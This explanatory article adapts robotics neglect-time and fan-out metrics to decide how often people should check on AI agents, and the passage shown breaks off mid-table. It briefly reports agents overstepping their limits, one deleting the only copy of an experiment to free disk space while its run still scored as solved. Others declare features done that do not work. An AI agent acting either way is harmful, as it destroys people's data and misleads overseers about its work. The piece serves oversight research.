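# How Long an AI Agent Can Safely Run Before a Human Checks In

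## What the question asks, and what the answer depends on

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, together with the software that runs it. A person gives the agent a task, such as fixing a fault in a program or answering a queue of customer messages, and the agent works on its own for seconds, hours or days. A check-in is any point when a person looks at the work and can correct, redirect or stop the agent. The agent's run time is the clock time between two check-ins. Frequent check-ins use up much of the time that the agent saves the person, but a mistake has longer to spread when check-ins are rare.

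Robotics researchers faced the same choice when they put one operator in charge of several robots. They described it using neglect time, which is how long a robot stays above a chosen level of performance without attention, and fan-out, which is the number of robots one operator can handle at once. The choice is more complicated for language-model agents because the risk of leaving one unsupervised changes from step to step. The same agent may read a file in one step and write to a customer in the next.

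### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the software that turns it into an agent. A harness translates the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text the model can read. A scaffold adds tools and services, such as a memory or a planning module.

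The harness starts the loop by sending the model the task and the record of the conversation so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Each round of model call, tool use and result is one step. The loop ends when the model replies with a closing message instead of another request.

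OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that a single turn of conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, can include many steps before control returns to the user. The user may see none of these steps. The closing message may report that the job is complete or ask a question. Often the real product is the files the agent changed along the way, and a person who reads only the closing message has not seen them.

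Nobody can say beforehand how many steps an agent will take to finish a job, because the model chooses its path as it goes. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses this to distinguish agents from workflows, whose path a programmer sets in advance. Developers therefore often give agents a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. That cap limits how much the agent does, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action before the agent reaches it.

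### What a person can do at a check-in

A check-in can start when the agent finishes or stops to ask something, when the harness holds an action until a person approves it, or when the person interrupts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can interrupt the loop at any point.

The person can then approve the next action, supply a missing fact, change the goal, take over the work or end it. Some software also lets the person undo earlier actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log of every action with an undo button beside each reversible one, regular snapshots of the files or documents the agent is working on, and a dry run that shows what a plan would change before the agent carries it out.

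Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why people interrupt Claude Code and why it stops on its own. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). A Claude model classified the reasons, so the percentages are rough.

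How people supervise the agent also changes with experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in, though the product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. Approval clicks are also a poor measure of check-ins, because people can approve an action without reading it.

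### Four quantities that people confuse

"This agent can work for five hours" might describe the agent's run time, or the time a person would need for the same job. A small case keeps such quantities apart. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a user who asks an agent to create a "like" button: the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result for the user to check. Put that button on a forum with 3,000 members, and let every like also send an email to the author of the post. Illustrative figures for the job might be:

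| Quantity | What it counts | The "like" button |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | Clock time the agent works between two check-ins | 24 minutes |
| Task length | Time a skilled person would need for the same job | 3 hours |
| Number of steps | Rounds of model call, tool use and result | 70 |
| Operator's minutes | Time the person in charge gives to the job | 11 minutes (2 to write the request, 9 to read the code and try the button) |

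Task length gets the most press coverage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. It measures difficulty, and METR says that it is not the time an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

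In early 2026, when METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand ran past roughly 42 minutes. These figures only weakly support Anthropic's conclusion that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle, though it may be true. An agent working at several times human speed would finish a task that takes a person five hours in perhaps an hour, which is not far from the longest turns. Turns can also be short because the job is done.

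An agent's run time can also exceed the length of its tasks. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an agent that answers support messages can run all week on five-minute tasks, and its time horizon has little to do with how long people should leave it unattended.

The number of steps matters because each step is another chance for the agent to make a mistake and to act on the world. Faster models take more steps in the same half hour. Anthropic says one mode of its Opus 4.6 model produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular mode. A team that switched to it but still checked every thirty minutes would let the agent take more steps between checks without having decided to.

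The operator's active time is hard to measure. Developers in a study by METR (2026) found it difficult to report how long a task had taken them, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. For an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) counted the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was steering several agents. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the operators' active time. METR treats that ratio as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The ratio does not account for how long the agents ran. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average,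 which saves operator time but does not make any single agent safer to leave unattended.

### What "safely" can mean

Suppose that in minute 5 of the "like" button job, the agent writes code that counts clicks without recording who clicked, so one member can like a post a hundred times. The agent's own tests pass, and everything it builds afterwards depends on the faulty code. In minute 20, it tests the email code on the live member list, and 3,000 people receive a message about a like that nobody gave.

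If "safely" means that the work is still correct, the safe run ended at minute 5. If it means only that the wasted work is tolerable, a developer who can accept losing ten minutes of the agent's work could check in at minute 15. If it means only avoiding serious harm, and the mass email counts as serious, any check-in before minute 20 would have been enough, provided the developer noticed what the agent was about to do.

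These limits could easily have come in a different order. If the agent had tried the email code in minute 3, the harm would have come first, while every line of the program was still correct. So avoiding serious harm is a separate requirement from doing the work correctly, and an agent that makes very few coding mistakes can still fail to meet it.

How much waste a person can tolerate depends on how much completed work a correction discards. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) ran agents on simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event or arranging travel, and changed the instructions partway through. One method restarted the whole job. Their own method went back only as far as the earliest action that both conflicted with the new instructions and had no exact undo. The two methods produced results of statistically indistinguishable quality, but the full restart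 wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. A late check-in therefore wastes less work if the tool can keep the sound part of a run. However, the experiment supplied the correction, whereas at a real check-in a person must first notice that something is wrong.

Periodic check-ins are a weak safeguard against serious harm. Anthropic warns, in documentation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent free to run any command can cause data loss, system corruption or the theft of private data. Any of these can happen in one step, so a person who checks every ten minutes will usually be too late. Preventing them requires stopping the agent before the action or withholding the tool.

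### Reversible and irreversible actions

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file or a web page changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, since deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee is compensable, because cancelling leaves an acceptable result but doesn't fully restore the earlier state. A settled payment is irreversible, and so is deleting the only copy of some data. They argue that no improvement in the model can make compensable or irreversible actions fully reversible, because a better planner cannot recall a delivered message. This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so its practical value depends on how people classify each action.

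These sources classify emails differently. Zhai and colleagues treat an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for agents' tools and puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders at the most severe level, even where the sender can delete the message. Much of the difference comes from what the email contains. An apology would be enough for 3,000 spurious "like" notices, but it would not help if an email revealed the members' home addresses. The stricter classification is the better default for an interval meant to prevent serious harm.

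Waghmare and Sufi also set out three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent restoring it must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets the first condition, but it doesn't help if an outsider has already read the changed state.

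Some of an agent's actions become harder to undo the longer it runs before a human checks in. An edit that is easy to undo after five minutes may be hard to undo after two days, once other people have built on it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but also erased whatever a colleague had added since.

Estimates of how common irreversible actions are depend on what is counted. Anthropic judged 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made by agents to be irreversible, or about one in 125. Waghmare and Sufi instead rated the tools that agents could use, and placed 115 of 536, or 21%, at their most severe level. Both figures rest on subjective judgements. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI help, the new rating matched the draft in only 75 cases and was more severe in 67. An average is also a poor guide to any one agent. A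 coding agent confined to a private copy of the files may never take an irreversible action, while an agent that answers customers takes one with every reply.

Reversible actions can also do harm. An agent that locks a pharmacy's staff out of their records for an hour may hurt someone, even though a single command restores access.

### What fixes the interval

Nobody knows beforehand that the fault will come in minute 5, so the decision has to rest on probabilities and consequences. The safe interval, which depends on five quantities, is the longest run time that keeps the expected loss and the chance of serious harm within limits set in advance.

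The failure rate is the chance, per unit of run time, that the agent makes an error it will not correct on its own. The speed at which damage then grows is low for a draft nobody has read and high for an agent that is placing orders. Reversibility is how much of that damage a person can still undo at the check-in. The detection probability is the chance that a check-in finds an error that is present, and when it is low, frequent check-ins give less protection than their number suggests. Each check-in also takes the operator's time, including the time needed to work out what the agent has been doing, and may leave the agent idle.

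All five depend on the work as well as on the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because programs can test it and its errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to judge it. An agent that drafted contracts as reliably as it wrote code would still need different check-in intervals for the two, because each contract review costs more and a bad clause can go unnoticed until a dispute.

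## How robotics researchers measured neglect and fan-out

Military drones have often needed several operators each. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes a push to have one person direct several aircraft instead. How many one person can direct depends on how long each machine can run without attention and how much attention it then needs. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich built a set of formulas from those two quantities in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Later researchers have mostly kept the formulas but corrected them, usually to give lower estimates of how many machines one person can handle.

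### The neglect curve

In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot has to cross a field of trees and rocks to reach a target. The operator gives it a compass direction. It drives that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its effectiveness at any moment is how fast it is approaching the target.

On one leg of the journey, the robot moves at full speed until it reaches an obstacle, then stops. The distance to the next obstacle varies, so its average effectiveness over many legs declines smoothly as the time since the operator last paid attention grows. A graph of this decline is called the neglect curve, and it shows the robot's neglect tolerance, or how well it performs over time without attention. Neglect time (NT) is the time at which the curve falls below the lowest effectiveness someone chooses to accept. The same robot therefore has a shorter NT with a threshold of 90% of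 full speed than with one of 50%.

The curve depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. If the field and the number of trees grow in proportion, NT stays the same because the robot meets obstacles just as often. Packing the trees closer together shortens NT. Slowing the robot down lengthens NT because the robot takes longer to reach the next tree, but it also takes longer to reach the target, so a robot with a long NT isn't necessarily a good one.

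Measuring effectiveness at a single moment can also be misleading, because a robot driving fast into a dead end scores well until it has to back out.

### From neglect time to fan-out

Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring one robot back to good performance, including the time to understand its state. Olsen and Goodrich call it "interaction effort", because nobody can put a stopwatch on thinking. With NT and IT in hand, three quantities follow:

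- Robot attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, is IT / (IT + NT).
- Free time, the share left over, is 1 minus robot attention demand.
- Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 1 divided by robot attention demand. That equals (NT + IT) / IT, or NT/IT + 1.

A robot with an NT of 20 minutes and an IT of 5 minutes takes up 5 minutes in every 25, or 20% of the operator's time. The fan-out is 25/5, or 5 robots. The operator spends five minutes on robot A, then five each on B, C, D and E, and gets back to A at minute 25, just as A's 20 minutes run out.

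Doubling NT to 40 minutes or halving IT to 2.5 minutes would raise the fan-out to 9. But a change to one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the robot needs more attention overall than a simpler machine.

The formula assumes identical robots. For mixed teams, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) instead tests whether each robot's NT is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose a fourth robot with an NT of only 12 minutes joins three of the robots above. The team fails the test because the other three need 15 minutes of attention. If the fourth robot were like the other three, the team would pass, and the operator would be busy for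 only 20 of every 25 minutes.

### Counting active robots

One way to measure neglect time (NT) is to put a robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time it until it stops making progress. Olsen and Wood tried this in *Fan-out* (2004), but the measured times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that operators redirected robots early when they saw them heading for a dead end, and gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with harder ones.

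Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from an operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They calculated fan-out as activity time / IT. Activity time equals NT plus any part of IT during which the robot is working. A car moves the whole time its driver is steering, so all of its IT counts as activity time, but its NT is almost zero and nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for weeks or months. In the example above, a robot that works throughout its five minutes of attention has an activity time of 25 minutes and a fan-out of 5. If it stands still during those minutes, its activity time is 20 minutes and the fan-out is 4, because a fifth robot would always be standing still while the operator attended to it.

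They tested this on a simulated search. Each operator had 18 robots to find 10 targets in a maze, each part of which stayed hidden until a robot visited it. The operator steered a robot by dragging its goal across the map. A "simple" robot drove straight at the goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot could slide around small obstacles, and a "plan" robot could see a short distance and work out a path. Eighteen robots were more than anyone could use, so they measured fan-out as the average number in motion. Measuring it by adding robots one at a time until the results stopped improving would have needed far more trials.

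Eight people took part in each competition and ran eight races. The average fan-outs were:

| Robot | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% blocked | 35% blocked, low-resolution display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

An easier maze nearly doubled the fan-out of the best robot. A display that forced people to scroll lowered the fan-out of all three robots. In another competition, tripling the speed of the simple robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, meaning the operator could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

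Olsen and Wood's main evidence for the formula is that activity time divided by fan-out came to about the same value for all three robots in the first two competitions. This evidence is weaker than it seems because each spell of activity began with a command, so average activity time divided by the average number of active robots is the average time between commands, regardless of what the operator was thinking. The experiment shows that people issued commands at much the same pace to clever robots as to simple ones, but not how much of that time each robot needed.

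The fan-outs probably also overstate how many robots a person could manage in ordinary work. In earlier trials, some paid volunteers didn't try very hard, and fan-out was low. Cash prizes for the winners raised it. The simulated robots also never crashed or fell into holes, so people had less reason to watch them than they would have with real robots. A motivated person managed nine robots in a short race, but might not manage as many over a working day.

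### The secondary-task method

Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring how much attention a robot takes by giving the operator a second task and seeing how much of it gets done, since counting robots in motion does not show this. In their hypothetical example, the operator guides a robot while counting the bullfinches that nest in the trees. If a new control panel lets the operator find more birds without delaying the robot, the robot must be taking less attention. Mental arithmetic or reading email would work just as well as the second task. The bird count does not convert neatly into minutes, but it is enough to compare control panels.

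Crandall and colleagues used the second task to trace the whole neglect curve. They asked 40 students to guide simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot and clicked a button, the software locked the student out of it for a random time between 5 and 60 seconds. The student meanwhile guided another robot or did two-digit sums. Because the software rather than the student set the length of the neglect, the researchers could see how performance changed after 10, 30 or 60 seconds alone. They could also see how quickly a robot recovered once a student returned from doing arithmetic.

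They measured performance by dividing the robot's progress along the shortest route to its goal by the progress it would have made at top speed. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a series of points marked on a map were still at about 40% of capacity. Robots steered by joystick, and robots told only which way to turn at the next junction, had dropped to zero or close to it.

Eight more students then drove a real robot around a condemned building, with the video game Tetris as the second task. The robot that followed map points again kept performing well for longer when neglected. But its estimate of its own position was often uncertain, so the points did not always land where the student intended, and the turn-by-turn method reached higher performance while a student was attending to the robot. In the simulator, following map points had been the better method overall. An NT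 measured in simulation can therefore be wrong for the real world even when the measurement method is sound.

In the most useful part of the study, Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements on single robots can predict how a team will do. They used neglect curves from 13 people to predict how long teams of three robots would need to collect nine goals, then compared the predictions with the times of 24 other people. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams made up mostly of turn-by-turn robots finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so the operators parked the robots in different regions and ignored any that had no goal nearby. Even so, the predicted ranking of the teams was almost the same as the real one. With only 9 to 15 runs for each combination of team and maze, the ranking is more reliable than the times.

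### Waiting for the operator

In the example with five robots, the operator gets back to robot A at the very minute it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that this almost never happens, and added wait time (WT) to the formula. WT is how long a robot that needs attention waits until the operator turns to it:

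fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With an NT of 20 minutes, an IT of 5 minutes and no waiting, fan-out is still 5. An average wait of 5 minutes reduces it to 20/(5 + 5) + 1, or 3.

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they had to queue behind another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had overlooked them. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all delay in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, with total delay including the time operators spent solving each problem.

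Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the operator's display gave. The 36% cut came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators had less to do, but they still failed to notice when a plan needed changing. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread the work, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between displays is weak evidence. The evidence that operators overlook machines in trouble is much stronger, since it happened with every display.

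The corrected formula is difficult to use for planning because it treats WT as a fixed number. Each extra robot makes the queue longer and gives the operator one more thing to overlook, so a wait measured with four drones is a poor guide to the wait with eight.

The simple formula also keeps the operator busy every minute of the five-robot schedule. Cummings and Mitchell point to several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four of the example robots would take up 80% of the operator's time and three would take up 60%, so under a 70% limit the operator could handle only three, even if no robot ever waits.

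### Switching costs and false alarms

A person who turns from one robot to another first has to work out where the new one is, what it was doing and what went wrong. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that the time this takes limits fan-out more than any limitation of the robots does. This time should be counted in IT, but it is easy to miss. If the operator in the example spends three of the five minutes getting oriented and two giving instructions, someone who timed only the instructions would calculate a fan-out of 20/2 + 1, or 11 robots instead of 5.

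None of these studies could isolate the time an operator needs to switch to a robot and understand its situation. Crandall and colleagues estimated it roughly from the delay between the operator's return and the moment the robot's performance began to improve. Cummings and Mitchell tracked cursor movements, which showed when a person started working on a drone but not when that person understood its situation. Olsen and Wood found indirect signs that the time grows with the size of the team. When bounce robots moved slowly enough for operators to keep more than four going, each command took about 40% longer than when the robots moved fast and fewer than two were going. Olsen and Wood attributed this to the extra work of surveying the team and switching between robots.

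Operators also spend time on robots that do not need it. Olsen and Goodrich compare this with a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a storm, the guard will watch trees waving in the car park. *Experimenting False Alarm Demand for Human Robot Interactions in Humanoid Soccer Robots* (Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2009) extended the neglect model to cover both needless and missed interventions. Its "false alarm demand" measures the additional load on the operator. In the running example, one needless five-minute visit per 25-minute round leaves time for four robots instead of five.

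The extended model matched the measured performance of real and simulated soccer robots better than the original did when false alarms were common. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *Experimenting Extended Neglect Tolerance Model for Human Robot Interactions in Service Missions*, found the same with a service robot that helped people walk. They added false alarms to the fan-out formula in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010), and the predicted number of robots fell significantly in every case they tried.

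### What the robot can do and what the operator believes

Olsen and Wood noticed that distrustful operators step in before a robot needs them. Observed neglect time therefore depends on both the robot's ability and the operator's opinion of it. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long the robot can operate by itself from how long the operator estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, which they call potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap between ability and estimate widens.

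In the example, overestimating or underestimating how long a robot can cope alone does damage. Each robot can cope for 20 minutes, so one operator can look after at most five. An operator who thinks robots can cope for only 10 minutes leaves each one alone for half as long as it could be, and can look after only 10/5 + 1, or 3. An operator who thinks they can cope for 40 minutes would calculate a fan-out of 9. If that operator runs five robots and returns to each after 40 minutes, each robot is idle for 20 minutes out of every 45, and on average fewer than three of the five are doing anything useful.

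In their study, the new model predicted the measured fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a different test setting. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes from three experiments that a more capable robot does not raise fan-out unless the operator's habits of attention also change. An organisation that buys better robots would gain very little if it kept its old inspection routine, and would be worse off than before if it relaxed the routine too far.

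By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, using mathematics and simulation, that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. The results may differ because the studies measure different things. A robot that sometimes has to wait can still add to the total area surveyed, so adding robots can be worthwhile even after some have begun to fall below the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a robot does while it waits. A stationary survey robot loses a little time, but participants in Cummings and Mitchell's study left drones flying into areas covered by enemy defences.

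### The numbers observed, and what they assume

Fan-outs in this literature range from below 1 to about 12. The drones that needed several operators each are at the low end, along with Olsen and Wood's fastest simple robots at 0.89. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Much of this spread comes from the kind of control, since a person who flies an aircraft by hand can attend to little else, while a person who only sets destinations can look after several aircraft. Operators can control more robots by commanding them in groups, but Perkins found that they then see less of what each robot is doing and have less power to direct it. No single figure from this range is a sensible default for another kind of work.

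The formulas also assume conditions that the experimenters mostly arranged in advance. One is that the robots are independent, which Crandall and colleagues define strictly to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The robots in their own three-robot teams could do each other's jobs, and where operators took advantage of this, the teams did better than predicted. Dependence can also hurt performance, as in Olsen and Wood's first trials, where all the robots started in the same corner and got in each other's way.

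The model also assumes that a decline in performance is visible. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, a robot in trouble stopped moving, so the software could immediately count it as inactive. They acknowledged that lack of progress is harder to detect in a more intelligent robot, which may have good reasons for taking a detour. A language-model agent can be even harder to assess, because it may keep producing plausible work long after making a mistake.

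Finally, someone has to choose the threshold. Crandall and colleagues based theirs on average performance, which suits a robot whose mistakes only waste a few seconds in a maze. But a robot that drives perfectly on 99 trips and falls down a staircase on the hundredth also has an excellent average. For cases like this, they suggested choosing the threshold so that the operator can be 90% confident that the robot will not fail. NT would then end when the chance of a failure reached 10%, however well the robot was performing on average. Even a 10% chance would be far too high if the robot could fall down a staircase with people on it.

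## How to measure neglect time for an AI agent

No published study appears to have measured neglect time on language-model agents. Researchers have recorded when mistakes occurred in thousands of agent runs, but they did not vary how long a person stayed away or time the person who came back. The definitions and protocol below are new and untested, and they adapt the method used for robots.

### What does not carry over from robots

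Unlike a stalled robot, an agent in trouble usually keeps working. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported no repository there. Hidden failures like this are common. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

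Crandall and colleagues knew the shortest route through their mazes, but no one knows the shortest way to complete a programming job, so testers cannot score an agent from moment to moment. A neglect curve for agents therefore has to count the runs that have gone wrong instead of averaging performance.

The operator's work is different too. When a robot starts moving again, the operator can see that the new instructions have worked, but a person who returns to an AI agent mostly has to read and check. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a social app with a coding agent that declares each feature done, then clicking through the feature to find the part that doesn't work. That is one developer's account, but a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026) found a similar concern. The most common worry, shared by 13 users, was subtle bugs that pass review. Some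 faults can't be found by clicking. In the single project that *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows, the clearest failures were in things like backups and monitoring, which the operator could not inspect directly.

Agents also stop on their own. The coding agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) was meant to run for tens of hours, but it frequently announced that it was done and waited for another message. An agent's useful run also ends when it stops to ask a question, even though it has not made an error.

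Finally, one action can do lasting harm even when the work goes well. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project still passed its tests, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

### The adapted definitions

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can run without attention before the share of runs containing an uncorrected error reaches a limit, q, chosen in advance. If q is 20%, NT is the time by which at least a fifth of runs contain such an error. Formally, if S(t) is the share of runs still free of uncorrected errors after t minutes without attention, NT is the earliest t at which S(t) ≤ 1 − q.

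The word "uncorrected" matters because agents often fix their own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. If every error counted, neglect time would end long before the agent needed human help.

Serious harm needs a separate neglect time. It is defined the same way, but the event is the agent's first seriously harmful action, whether or not the work is correct, and the acceptable share is much smaller, perhaps 1% or 0.1%.

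Interaction time (IT) is the sum of three parts:

IT = re-orientation + verification + correction

Re-orientation is working out what the agent has done and its current state. Verification is checking whether the work is right. Correction is fixing any errors and getting the agent working properly again. Interaction time (IT) depends on how long the agent has run alone. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) treated the effect of an operator's attention on a robot as dependent on how long the robot had been alone. The dependence is probably stronger for AI agents, since an agent that runs four times as long can leave four times as much to read.

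### Choosing the tasks and withholding attention

The tasks should be a random sample of the work the agent will do, including the awkward jobs. The testers should write down what counts as an error, the value of q, and the limit for serious harm before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the threshold that gives the longest NT.

Next, the testers use software to lock the operator out and run the agent for a length of time drawn at random from a set such as 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The short runs let them time the operator after short absences, though long runs alone would be enough to find when errors occur. Telling the agent to work for 45 minutes can't replace the lock-out, because the agent may not keep to the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents time limits from about a minute to several days and found that Astra kept to them but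 Fable did not.

Testers also need a rule for agents that stop early. They can end the run there and log the reason, or send an automatic reply. In *Is this machine playing?*, the experimenters used an automatic reply to ask the agent to keep doing whatever it wanted. That kept the agent going, but after a few hours it often fell into idling loops, and the experimenters began resetting it every hour. Testers who do the same are measuring the agent together with the replies and resets, so the neglect time applies only if the agent will have them in ordinary use.

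These tests should run on a copy of the real system, because they involve letting the agent's mistakes continue uncorrected. A copy is good enough for measuring errors in the work, but it cannot show how often the agent would harm outsiders, for example by emailing the wrong customer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs in sandboxes, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or third-party system.

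### Dating the first uncorrected error

Reviewers then read the complete record of each run and note the time of the first error that the agent never corrected. The operator should not be one of them, and they should have as much time as they need.

Dating a failure requires a written rule, because reasonable people date the same failure differently. Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each of 1,184 failed coding runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The run became unrecoverable, meaning the agent never got back on course, at about step 12. Outward signs of trouble, where there were any, appeared at about step 16. Neglect time should be measured to the earliest of these points. Measuring to the visible sign would assume that every failure has one, and would more than double the figure.

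A failure can be dated even earlier, to the first fault that led to it. Wang and colleagues compared this fault with the step that human labellers had called decisive. The fault came earlier in 37 of 88 runs, usually because the agent's plan contained the wrong assumption before the agent acted on it. They used a language model to find the first fault and report no check of its results against human reviewers using the same protocol. But using the first fault makes sense for neglect time, since a person who checked in after the plan was written would already have had something to correct.

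Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. That condition is fair for judging an agent, but neglect time (NT) should be measured without it, because an agent given an out-of-date price list will produce wrong invoices even if it isn't to blame.

Two reviewers should independently date the events in each run, and a third should settle disagreements. Rahman and colleagues did this and report agreement of 0.73 on which step was the first mistake, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues report at least 0.94 for the three points they dated, but both of their reviewers worked from the same draft, written by a language model, which would tend to make their answers more alike.

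In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Reviewers can't pinpoint when the error happened in such runs, but they can record the last moment when the work was clearly sound and the first when it clearly was not. Using the earlier time gives a more cautious estimate of neglect time.

An error made just before the lock-out ends is also hard to judge, because the agent might have been about to fix it. Successful recoveries in Zhao and colleagues' runs took a median of five steps, so letting the agent continue on the copy for about ten steps would in many cases show whether it fixes the error.

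Restarting the agent many times from successive points in a run takes more compute but avoids much of the judgement. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses this method to find the step at which the agent's chance of success drops sharply. Across 60 coding runs, that step came at a median of 27% of the way through. The method works only for jobs with an automatic test of success, and locating one error precisely could take dozens of restarts.

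### Drawing the survival curve

Many runs will end without an error because the agent finishes, stops to ask something or reaches the end of the lock-out. A clean run of 15 minutes shows that the first error would have come after minute 15, but not when. Statisticians call such runs censored. Leaving them out makes the agent look worse than it is, and assuming they would never have gone wrong makes it look better than it is.

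The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which medical researchers use to account for patients who leave a trial. Each run counts for as long as the testers observed it. The curve starts at 100% and falls only when an error occurs. It then drops to its previous value times the fraction of runs still under observation that had no error at that moment.

Here is an invented log of ten runs in which an agent adds features to a web forum. The rows are sorted by the time of each run's first uncorrected error, or by the time the run ended if it had none.

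| Run | Lock-out | What the reviewers recorded | Runs still under observation | Share free of error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 min | Error at minute 8 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 15 min | Finished at minute 12, no error | 9 | 90% |
| C | 15 min | Lock-out ended at minute 15, no error | 8 | 90% |
| D | 45 min | Error at minute 21 | 7 | 77% |
| E | 45 min | Stopped to ask at minute 26, no error | 6 | 77% |
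| F | 30 min | Lock-out ended at minute 30, no error | 5 | 77% |
| G | 60 min | Error at minute 34 | 4 | 58% |
| H | 45 min | Lock-out ended at minute 45, no error | 3 | 58% |
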